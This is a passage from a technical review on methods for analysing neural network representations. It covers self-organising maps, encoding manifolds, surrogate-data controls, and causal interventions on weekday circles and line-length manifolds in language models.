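Another option is to give the units a layout. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, did this for the last hidden layer of AlexNet, which has 4,096 units. They used a self-organising map, an algorithm that fits a flat grid to a cloud of points. Their 20-by-20 grid had 400 units, each with a preferred pattern across the 4,096 AlexNet units. The algorithm repeatedly adjusted these patterns towards AlexNet's responses to 50,000 photographs, while keeping the patterns of neighbouring grid units similar.

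Doshi and Konkle then tested the grid with pictures of 120 animals and 120 objects. Units that responded more to animals occupied one large zone, and units that responded more to objects occupied another. Units that responded more to large things were also in separate zones from those that responded more to small things. Face-selective units clustered mostly inside the animal zone, and scene-selective units clustered mostly inside the object zone. Face-selective and scene-selective regions have the same arrangement in the human visual cortex.

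The zones do not depend on recognising the objects. Doshi and Konkle also used distorted pictures that kept the texture and rough form of the originals but could not be identified by people. The map of animal and object preferences for these pictures correlated at 0.93 with the map for the originals, and the map of size preferences at 0.85. Differences in texture and form are therefore enough to produce the zones, though a researcher who saw only the original pictures might have called them "animate" and "inanimate".

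The grid also differed from the brain. The cortex has three parallel zones, for large objects, small objects and animals of any size, while the grid had four because it separated large animals from small ones. The grid also had a compact cluster for cars, which the brain lacks, and no distinct cluster for bodies.

When an algorithm imposes a layout, the layout's smoothness can't validate it, because the self-organising map would place similar patterns side by side whatever data it received. The content of the layout can be informative, though, because the algorithm has no built-in information about animals, size or faces. Doshi and Konkle repeated the procedure with an untrained AlexNet, with randomly tuned grid units and with raw pixels. The large zones for animals and size did not appear in any of these, so the zones found with the trained network reflect something it learned.

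But they reflect the geometry of the layer as a whole. Each grid unit is a weighted combination of AlexNet's units, so its position doesn't help check a tuning function fitted to one of the original 4,096 units. Doshi and Konkle found that AlexNet's representational geometry already separated large and small animals before they added the grid.

More recent work builds a layout into the model during training. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Margalit and colleagues (2024) gave the units of an image network fixed positions on a simulated sheet and trained the network with an extra loss term that favours similar responses in nearby units. *TopoLM*, by Rathi and colleagues, applies the same principle to a language model trained to predict the next word, and reports clusters of units that respond to similar kinds of text.

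These models give positions to the network's own units, but the cortical check becomes circular because training makes neighbours respond alike, and units that respond alike receive similar centres. The extra training term also changes the weights, so a result from such a network may not hold for an ordinary one. These models are more useful for testing the fitting procedure. If the procedure gives distant centres to two neighbours with nearly identical responses, the search has probably got stuck or the data do not determine the centre.

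### Arranging units by their responses

Units without anatomical positions can still be arranged by what they respond to. A researcher can treat each unit, rather than each stimulus, as a point and base the distance between two units on how differently they respond to the stimuli. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues call this arrangement an encoding manifold in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026).

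The two layers with identical RDMs have the same distances between stimuli but different distances between units. Unit 1 responds to the dog, horse, bicycle and lorry with −2, −2, 2 and 2, and unit 2 with −1, 1, −1 and 1. The distance between these two sets of responses is √20, or 4.47. In the rotated layer, the responses of units 3 and 4 differ by 2.83 for every stimulus, so the distance between them is √32, or 5.66.

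To compare two arrangements of units, Bertram and colleagues use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Like soft matching, it allows a unit to split its match between several partners. Unlike soft matching, it never compares a unit in one network directly with a unit in the other. It looks for the matching under which the distances within one network best agree with the distances within the other:

GW² = min Σ |Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ|² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ

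Here C contains the distances between units in the first network, D contains those in the second, and πᵢⱼ is the share of the match that links unit i to unit j. The sum runs over every pair of units i and k in the first network and every pair j and l in the second. For the two small layers, the best matching is one to one, and GW is (5.66 − 4.47)/√2, or 0.84. Bertram and colleagues turn this distance into a similarity. They divide it by the distance to a cloud in which every unit lies at the same point, then subtract the result from 1. The distance to that cloud is 4.47/√2, or 3.16, so the similarity is 1 − 0.84/3.16, or 0.73.

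With real data, the method first summarises the units' responses with a non-negative factorisation. It then links units that respond alike and uses those links to place the units on a map with few dimensions. Applied to recordings from the mouse retina, it recovers known cell types as separate clusters. In mouse V1, where nobody has identified discrete types, it produces a continuum. These results provide some independent support for the method, because biologists can identify retinal cell types by other means.

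Arranging neurons by their responses need not reproduce their anatomical layout. *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* built encoding manifolds for several visual areas and found that each was organised by whether neurons preferred gratings (striped patterns) or natural scenes. It also placed neurons from all the areas on one manifold and found the areas thoroughly mixed, so neurons with similar tuning were often in different areas.

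A researcher can use an encoding manifold in place of the cortex and check whether fitted centres change smoothly across it. If both come from the same stimuli, the check is circular, because the same responses determine the manifold and the centres. Building the manifold from one set of stimuli and fitting the centres with another avoids this. Smooth centres would then mean that units which respond alike to the first set also respond alike to the second. This tests whether the similarities between units are stable, but even if they are, a Gaussian might be the wrong description of every unit.

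### The same geometry with different units

Bertram and colleagues used encoding manifolds to show that training can reorganise a layer's units while hardly changing its geometry. They trained small image networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and studied the 800 units just before the output. Ordinary networks learned only to classify the digits. Clustered networks were trained with an extra term that pulled together the responses of units that preferred the same digit and pushed apart the responses of units that preferred different digits. Both kinds classified about 98.5 per cent of the digits correctly. The ordinary networks had units with graded responses to several digits, while many units in the clustered networks responded sharply to one.

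They trained 20 networks of each kind from different random starting weights and scored both kinds against the ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Encoding manifold similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, so a researcher who had only the first three scores would have had no reason to suspect that the units were organised differently. This result goes further than the hypothetical rotation of units 1 and 2 because both kinds of network were trained.

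The fall in encoding manifold similarity is unsurprising, since the extra term encourages the clustering that this measure detects. The small change in the other scores is more informative, though they were somewhat sensitive to the term. When the researchers made it five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and encoding manifold similarity to 0.284.

The two kinds of network also differed in ways that the extra term did not directly specify. In the clustered networks, each digit's score depended on fewer units, and different digits shared fewer of them. The clustered networks also seemed less robust to blur, with an average accuracy of 28.2 per cent at the three strongest levels, compared with 31.8 per cent for the other networks. This evidence is weak, because the difference is significant only when the three levels are combined. On the original, unblurred digits, the clustered networks were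 also slightly but significantly less accurate (98.3 per cent against 98.6).

This workshop paper covers one small network, one easy task and one way of clustering the units, and Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks may behave differently. The extra term changed both the sharpness of tuning and the wiring, so the experiment can't separate their effects. No one has tested the encoding manifold measure on pairs of systems whose circuits are known to differ. The experiment shows that, in a trained network, either the geometry or the organisation of units can change without a matching change in the other, but not how often this happens.

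Their other experiments don't establish how often this happens either. From each of 17 data sets, they drew samples of about 100 units, either spread across the encoding manifold or bunched into ten groups, and compared each sample with the full population. For one set of recordings from mouse V1, the RSA score was 0.88 for both samples. For a network that models mouse visual cortex, it was 0.88 for the spread sample and 0.75 for the bunched one. For a vision transformer, it was 0.94 for the spread sample and 0.98 for the bunched one. According to the paper, the standard scores can't distinguish the samples, which is too strong for some of these cases.

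For the vision transformer, Bertram and colleagues treated each dimension of the hidden state at each token as a unit. Rotating those dimensions would change the encoding manifold without changing the output, so the neurons with an elementwise nonlinearity would be a better choice too.

### Checks that need no layout

In place of the cortical check, a researcher can run a series of control analyses, starting with the easiest. The first is to test the tuning function on new stimuli, preferably from a different collection. The second is to fit each unit's tuning function in a similarity space built without that unit. If a fit fails either test, the researcher does not need to run the remaining controls.

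The next control is an untrained copy of the network. Random weights already turn similar pictures into similar activation patterns, so an untrained network can produce an orderly map and units that seem tuned. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans, testing each trained network against an untrained version of the same design on the same 62 pictures of objects. For a tuning model, the number to compare is the Gaussian's advantage over a plane on held-out stimuli, not the plane's own score, which only reflects how much variance the map keeps. If the Gaussian's advantage is the same in both copies, it comes from the architecture or the pictures.

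Surrogate data help to identify what remains. The researcher generates an artificial activation matrix with the same means and covariances between units as the real one, but no other structure. In matrix form,

U* = 1m + ZC^½

where 1 is a column of ones, m is a row with each unit's mean, C is the covariance matrix of the real units, and Z is a table of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The surrogate has almost the same principal components as the real data, and the same share of variance on each.

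A Gaussian hill should predict such data no better than a plane. When all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the best prediction of a unit's response from position on the map is exactly a plane, because the axes that the map omits are unrelated to those it keeps. Suppose that in the real data the plane explains 10 per cent of a unit's variance on held-out stimuli and the Gaussian explains 14 per cent. If both explain about 10 per cent in the surrogate, the extra 4 points depend on something the covariances do not capture, such as a real peak.

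The Gaussian's advantage might also come only from the floor at zero that many units have. To check, the researcher can match the covariances of the values before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, then apply the same replacement to the surrogate. If the Gaussian now gains 3 points on the surrogate, most of its original advantage was due to the floor.

The fifth check is to repeat the analysis on networks trained from other random starting weights. A unit in one network has no fixed counterpart in another, so the simplest comparison is between whole layers, for example the share of units that a Gaussian describes better than a plane. To compare single units, the researcher can pair them across two networks by soft matching on half of the stimuli, then use the other half to test whether paired units have similar centres. Both fits must use the same map, such as one from a third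 network.

### Recovering a known model

All these checks assume that the better-scoring model is the right one. A researcher can test this assumption by generating data from a known model, running the full analysis and seeing whether that model scores best. Lin and Kriegeskorte tested their transformed distances this way, generating data from a known network layer and using that layer and others as candidate models.

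Avitan and Golan, in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used the method to examine a common way of comparing networks with people. They used 20 image networks and about 4.5 million human choices from the odd-one-out task. For each network, they fitted a matrix of weights that transforms its activations to predict the choices. They also adjusted the randomness of each network's simulated choices to match that of people, who agree with the majority about 68 per cent of the time.

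Avitan and Golan then used each fitted network as a source of artificial choices. They fitted all 20 networks, including the source, to those choices from scratch and tested them on new images. The analysis succeeded if the source scored highest. They repeated this with 30 random samples of stimuli, giving 600 simulations for each data set size. Guessing would identify the source 5 per cent of the time.

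With a few thousand choices, the analysis identified the network that had generated the data in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations. Its accuracy was below 50 per cent with 100,000 choices and below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, did not improve accuracy. The analysis also erred systematically, repeatedly selecting one version of CLIP when another network had generated the data.

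Much of the problem came from the flexibility of the fit. Fitting the weights moved every network's geometry towards the human one, and the networks that had to move furthest were harder to identify. With fewer adjustable weights, the networks were easier to tell apart but predicted human behaviour less well. Choosing the method that predicts best would therefore mean choosing one that is worse at identifying the right network. Avitan and Golan caution that their percentages apply to this set of networks and to behavioural data, and that the trade-off may be milder or more severe for neural recordings.

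The same test is easy to run on tuning functions. The researcher uses the stimuli's actual positions on the map to simulate some units with Gaussian tuning, some with planes and some with ramps, then fits all three functions to each unit. The simulated units also need a realistic amount of unexplained variance, or the test will be far too easy. If the tuning function explains 8 per cent of a real unit's variance, it should explain 8 per cent of a simulated unit's, with surrogate data supplying the rest.

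A wide enough Gaussian can approximate a plane, so it will sometimes fit better by chance even when a plane generated the data. The simulations show how much better the Gaussian must fit before the difference is reliable. They also show how far the fitted centres fall from the true ones, which matters more than the score for naming a unit after its centre. If the typical error is as large as the distance between the dog and the horse, the fit doesn't justify calling any unit a horse unit.

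## Testing whether the network uses the structure

A tuning function that passes all these controls describes its unit correctly, but later layers may not use what it describes. In the layer with units A, B and C, suppose the network's only output is a vehicle score equal to 4 minus unit A's response. The bicycle and the lorry score 4, and the dog and the horse score 0. The map of this layer has a size axis, and unit B is perfectly tuned along it, but deleting unit B would leave every score unchanged.

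### What makes a response a representation

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain activity. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that a response represents something into four kinds. In their notation, r is the response, s is the property it may represent, and n is any other property:

| | Question | Measure |
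|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Does the response carry information about the property? | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | Does the property account for the variation in the response? | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | Does the response stay the same when only other properties change? | 1 − I(n; r \| s) / H(r \| s) |
| Functionality | Do later stages use the information? | change the response and observe the effect |

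H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and I is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The bar means "once s is known". Unit 3 from the rotated layer gives a different response to each of the four stimuli. If the stimuli are equally common, H(r) is 2 bits, and the entropy of the category, animal or vehicle, is 1 bit. The response fully determines the category, so the unit's sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is ½. Its invariance is 0 because the remaining bit depends entirely on size.

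Pohl and colleagues note that researchers often estimate sensitivity with decoding models and specificity with encoding models. The score of a tuning function is therefore evidence about specificity. The formulas can mislead when applied to a network, because its activations are continuous and free of noise. If a unit gives a thousand different responses to a thousand photographs, each exact response identifies its photograph, and the unit has a sensitivity of 1 to every property the photographs have. Testing a decoder on new photographs gives a more sensible estimate of sensitivity.

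The first three measures require only recordings, but testing functionality requires an intervention. In one example from the paper, a person decides whether to eat an apple, and one brain area represents how ripe it is. Activity spills over into a second area that plays no part in the decision. The second area's activity still predicts both the ripeness and the decision, so recordings can make it look functional. Direct stimulation provides much stronger evidence. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion, monkeys' reports of the motion shifted towards that direction.

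### Moving, removing and keeping

Stimulating a brain changes many neurons at once and only roughly. In a network, a researcher can write any pattern into a layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. Let h be a stimulus's activation pattern, h̄ the mean pattern, and R a matrix whose columns are the map's axes, expressed as directions of length one in activation space. PCA supplies these directions for a Euclidean map. The stimulus's position on the map is p = Rᵀ(h − h̄), and three interventions follow:

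| Test | New pattern |
|---|---|
| Move the stimulus to position p′ | h + R(p′ − p) |
| Remove the mapped dimensions | h − Rp |
| Keep only the mapped dimensions | h̄ + Rp |

The dog's pattern is (4, 1, 2) and the mean pattern is (2, 2, 2). Moving the dog along the horizontal axis to the vehicle side gives (0, 1, 2), which raises its vehicle score from 0 to 4. Moving it up the size axis to the horse's position gives (4, 3, 2), and the score stays at 0. Removing the horizontal axis sets unit A to 2 for every stimulus, so every score becomes 2 and the output no longer separates animals from vehicles. Keeping only the horizontal axis leaves every score unchanged. The size axis fails all three tests that the horizontal axis passes, even though both are equally real features of the map.

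Some researchers remove a dimension by setting it to zero instead of to its mean. In this example, that would set unit A to 0 and give every stimulus a score of 4. The network would then seem to classify dogs as vehicles, but only because the intervention gave unit A the value it has for vehicles. Removal can also miss a structure that the network uses, if a second group of units carries the same information and later layers can use that group instead.

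Moving a stimulus is the most informative of the three tests because it gives a graded prediction. The unit in the next layer described earlier has a Gaussian centred on the lorry with a width of 2. If the dog's pattern is moved in a straight line to the lorry's position, the Gaussian predicts that the unit's response will rise from 0.08 to 0.54 at the halfway point and 1.00 at the end. Moving the pattern the same distance in a random direction serves as a control, because any large change may disturb the output.

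### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, applied these tests to circles they had found in language models. They grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by similarity and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

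To find out whether models use the circles, they wrote prompts that require calendar arithmetic, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven intervals give 49 prompts, and twelve months and twelve intervals give 144. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
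| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues took the hidden states at the token for the starting day or month, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then replaced the position for one starting day or month with the position for another, such as Monday with Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. This combines moving the stimulus with keeping only the mapped dimensions. They repeated this for every prompt and every alternative starting point, 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months. They measured the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, for the original answer and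 the new one.

In early layers, changing the hidden state's position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire state, especially for weekdays. The researchers also moved the state to points across the circle's plane, out to twice its radius. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

A circle fitted to a small set of prompts may be specific to them. The sparse autoencoder's plane helps check this, because the researchers found it without using these prompts. In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening in that plane shifted the logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle. More negative values mean a stronger effect. When the researchers used both unchanged in layer 6, the logit difference was −2.32 for the autoencoder's plane, but the fitted circle had no useful effect (0.029).

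### The circle and the calculation

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. The paper had looked for a different method, in which the model turns the circle, so that two days from Monday is two-sevenths of a full turn, but did not find it. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic use circular representations in a similar way.

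They located the calculation by searching for a few directions in the hidden state along which copying the values from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. At the last token, copying the values for the starting month changed the answer as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after the block, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the block had combined the month with the interval. Yet probes found no reliable circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

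Copying between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied activations along the answer's directions from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Two questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. The model gave the copied sum in over 60 per cent of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too large.

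Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the block's neurons, because their outgoing weights pointed towards the answer's directions. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the other neurons in the block to zero instead reduced accuracy only to 86 per cent, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers.

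A model with a single peak could not describe the 28 neurons, because each one's activity rises and falls repeatedly as the sum increases, with a period such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to 6 and 16, and a Gaussian over the number line would capture only one of its peaks. None of the periods is 7 or 12, so a map of weekdays or months would not lead to the right description either.

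The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the day at the day's own token, early in the network, and so changed the input to the calculation. Their result shows that the circle carries the identity of the day, but not that the model performs the addition on the circle. Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may be specific to the one model they studied.

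### Between the days

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also tested whether positions between two days mean anything, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the hidden states in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the hidden state from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

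Probability passed through the intermediate days in order along the curve, whereas along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers measured the total deviation of the outputs from those the model produces without intervention, where 0 means no deviation. For weekdays it was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

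These results affect how to read distances on a map. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the distances between days in the hidden states with the distances between the model's outputs. Distances along the curve correlated with the output distances at 0.99, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.89. In a task about people's ages, the difference was much larger, 0.999 against 0.36. Classical MDS on Euclidean distances uses straight-line distances, so it can distort such a curve in the same way it bends a gradient into a horseshoe.

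Layer 28 is near the end of the network, however, where a small change in the hidden state translates almost directly into a small change in the output. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the movement in layer 2 of the same model, which leaves most of the network to process the result. This time the output changed in steps, hardly moving while the state was near a day, then changing quickly as the state moved to the next one.

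They also looked for inputs that would fall in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had observed that "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, which suggests a continuous scale of time, but they hadn't tested this by intervention. In the new experiments, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant descriptions such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount.

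The decisive test used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of the day up to halfway towards that of a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long move in the direction outside the circle that separates late times from early ones made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A move in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the circle, where a small trace of it had appeared.

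Uncertainty about the day didn't place the hidden state between two days on the circle either. When a prompt gave two possible days for a flight ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the state moved from one day towards the circle's centre instead of around the edge. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states. They acknowledge that the stepped response is partly explained by the day names being separate words in the vocabulary, and that a continuous property such as colour might behave differently. For weekdays, though, a unit whose fitted centre lies between Monday and Tuesday peaks at a position that ordinary inputs don't seem to reach.

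### How a model tracks the length of a line

Anthropic's study of line breaks concerns a property with many more values. Some text, such as old email, has a line break before any word that would push the line past a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to track the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word. None of these numbers appears in its input, which consists of tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

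Gurnee and colleagues decomposed the activations with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features responded to the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a range of counts that overlapped with its neighbour's. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. The features are the closest result in this field to the hill-shaped tuning that a representational tuning model assumes, although the researchers chose character count as the axis themselves and the units are crosscoder features rather than neurons.

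They then averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a long twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe had already predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A nearly perfect linear fit therefore doesn't rule out a curved structure, though on its own it might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

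Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six dimensions. In the first, removing them in an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. As a control, the researchers removed random subspaces of the same size. In the second, they took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation pattern for that count, and added the average for another count. They did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing the activations only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

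Later in the network, the model compares the count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that each value lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is almost full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can, and together they produce a two-dimensional representation of the space left. The same removal and substitution tests confirmed that this representation affects the output.

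The evidence for the remaining steps is of other kinds:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Characters so far (six dimensions) | removal and substitution |
| Characters remaining (two dimensions) | removal and substitution |
| Attention heads compare the count with the width | weights, attention patterns and altered prompts |
| The model compares the space left with the next word | a flat boundary separates breaks from non-breaks |
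| The model combines the widths of several earlier lines | not studied |

In the altered prompts, the researchers changed the input instead of editing the activations. Some of the relevant heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted these characters into ordinary prose, the heads attended to them as well as to the previous line break, and the model became less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

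The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. The flat boundary, drawn through averaged activations, ranks a random true break above a random non-break 91 per cent of the time. This shows that the information is easy to extract from the averaged activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that boundary to extract it.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because it is a closed model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. They report that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

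### What the map leaves out

These studies started from properties that are easy to name. A researcher who starts from the map instead may miss a property that the network depends on. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with experiments from the group's earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). The group trained a small network to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about strings of binary digits. One answer was a simple linear function of the input, and the other was a highly nonlinear function.

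The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. But in the last layer before the output, the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. The first few principal components separated the inputs by the easy answer but almost not at all by the hard one. Even units that carried information about the hard answer usually responded more to the easy one.

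Two directions with very different variances can affect an output equally, because the next layer's weights can compensate for the difference. If one direction takes the values 1 and −1 and another takes 0.3 and −0.3, the first has about eleven times the variance, but weights of 1 and 3.33 give them the same influence on the output. A map that showed only the higher-variance direction would omit one that affects the output just as much.

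The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Under RSA, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained on several hard questions computed the same answers, yet they resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions.

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features they learn first take up more variance. Training a network on the hard question before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. A second cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several internal forms that no linear map converts into one another. For instance, a network can draw its intermediate boundaries in different ways to detect that exactly one of two digits is 1. Several such forms in one layer spread the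 feature's variance over many directions. A feature's frequency in the training data and its position in an output sequence also matter.

A keep-only test can reveal the omission if the researcher checks every kind of output. If keeping only a two-dimensional map preserves the easy answers but reduces the hard ones to chance, the map lacks something the network needs. The test also has to cover new kinds of input. Suppose the score in the small example depended on unit C as well as unit A. Unit C responds identically to the dog, horse, bicycle and lorry, so replacing it with its mean would not change their scores. But the motorcycle, which raises unit C from 2 to 5, would get the wrong score.

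Friedman and colleagues found failures like this in the paper on simplified models mentioned earlier. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on inputs similar to the training data, but less like them on inputs that required systematic generalisation. A map that passes a keep-only test on familiar stimuli therefore summarises the network's behaviour on those stimuli well, but may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

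### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can also make a subspace appear to have a role it doesn't have. As Makelov and colleagues described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), this can happen when the subspace combines a unit carrying information that later layers ignore with another unit that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

Suppose unit D gives 1 for vehicles and −1 for animals, but has no outgoing weight. Unit E gives 0 for every stimulus, but any output from it would be added to the vehicle score. The network gets its information about vehicles from somewhere else. The dog's pattern across D and E is (−1, 0) and the lorry's is (1, 0). Along the direction halfway between the two units, (1, 1)/√2, the dog lies at −0.71 and the lorry at 0.71. Moving the dog to the lorry's position along this direction adds 1 to both units and gives (0, 1).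 Unit E is now active, so the vehicle score rises by 1.

The intervention works as predicted, but it does so through a route that the network never uses. Replacing the dog's whole pattern with the lorry's gives (1, 0), which leaves the score unchanged, even though the direction appears to carry the distinction between animals and vehicles. Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in GPT-2, in a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and in the recall of facts. They also presented a subspace that they considered genuine.

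In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also include explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply is right that we shouldn't reject a direction merely because later layers ignore part of it. If units D and E both gave 1 for vehicles and −1 for animals, the same diagonal direction would fairly describe the layer, even though unit D would still have no effect. Replacing the whole pattern would then raise the dog's score by 2, as would changing unit E alone. In the misleading case, neither change affects the score. These two comparisons distinguish the cases but don't settle what counts as an illusion, and both take little compute.

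Maps built from distances are less prone to this problem than directions chosen for their effect on the output. In the misleading example, only unit D varies, so the map's single axis is unit D, and moving the dog along it has no effect, as it should. A search optimised to change the output could find the diagonal instead. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of search, so their tests on individual neurons and their copying between tasks are important. In the weekday study, intervening on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state, as expected from a genuine subspace.

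A successful intervention may miss a second structure that the network also uses. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2024 that writing a new value into a linear feature can override a nonlinear feature that would otherwise have influenced the answer. In these experiments, the circle of weekdays could be sufficient to set the day even if other dimensions also contribute when nobody intervenes. Removing only the circle would test for that contribution, because any remaining accuracy would have to come from outside the circle.
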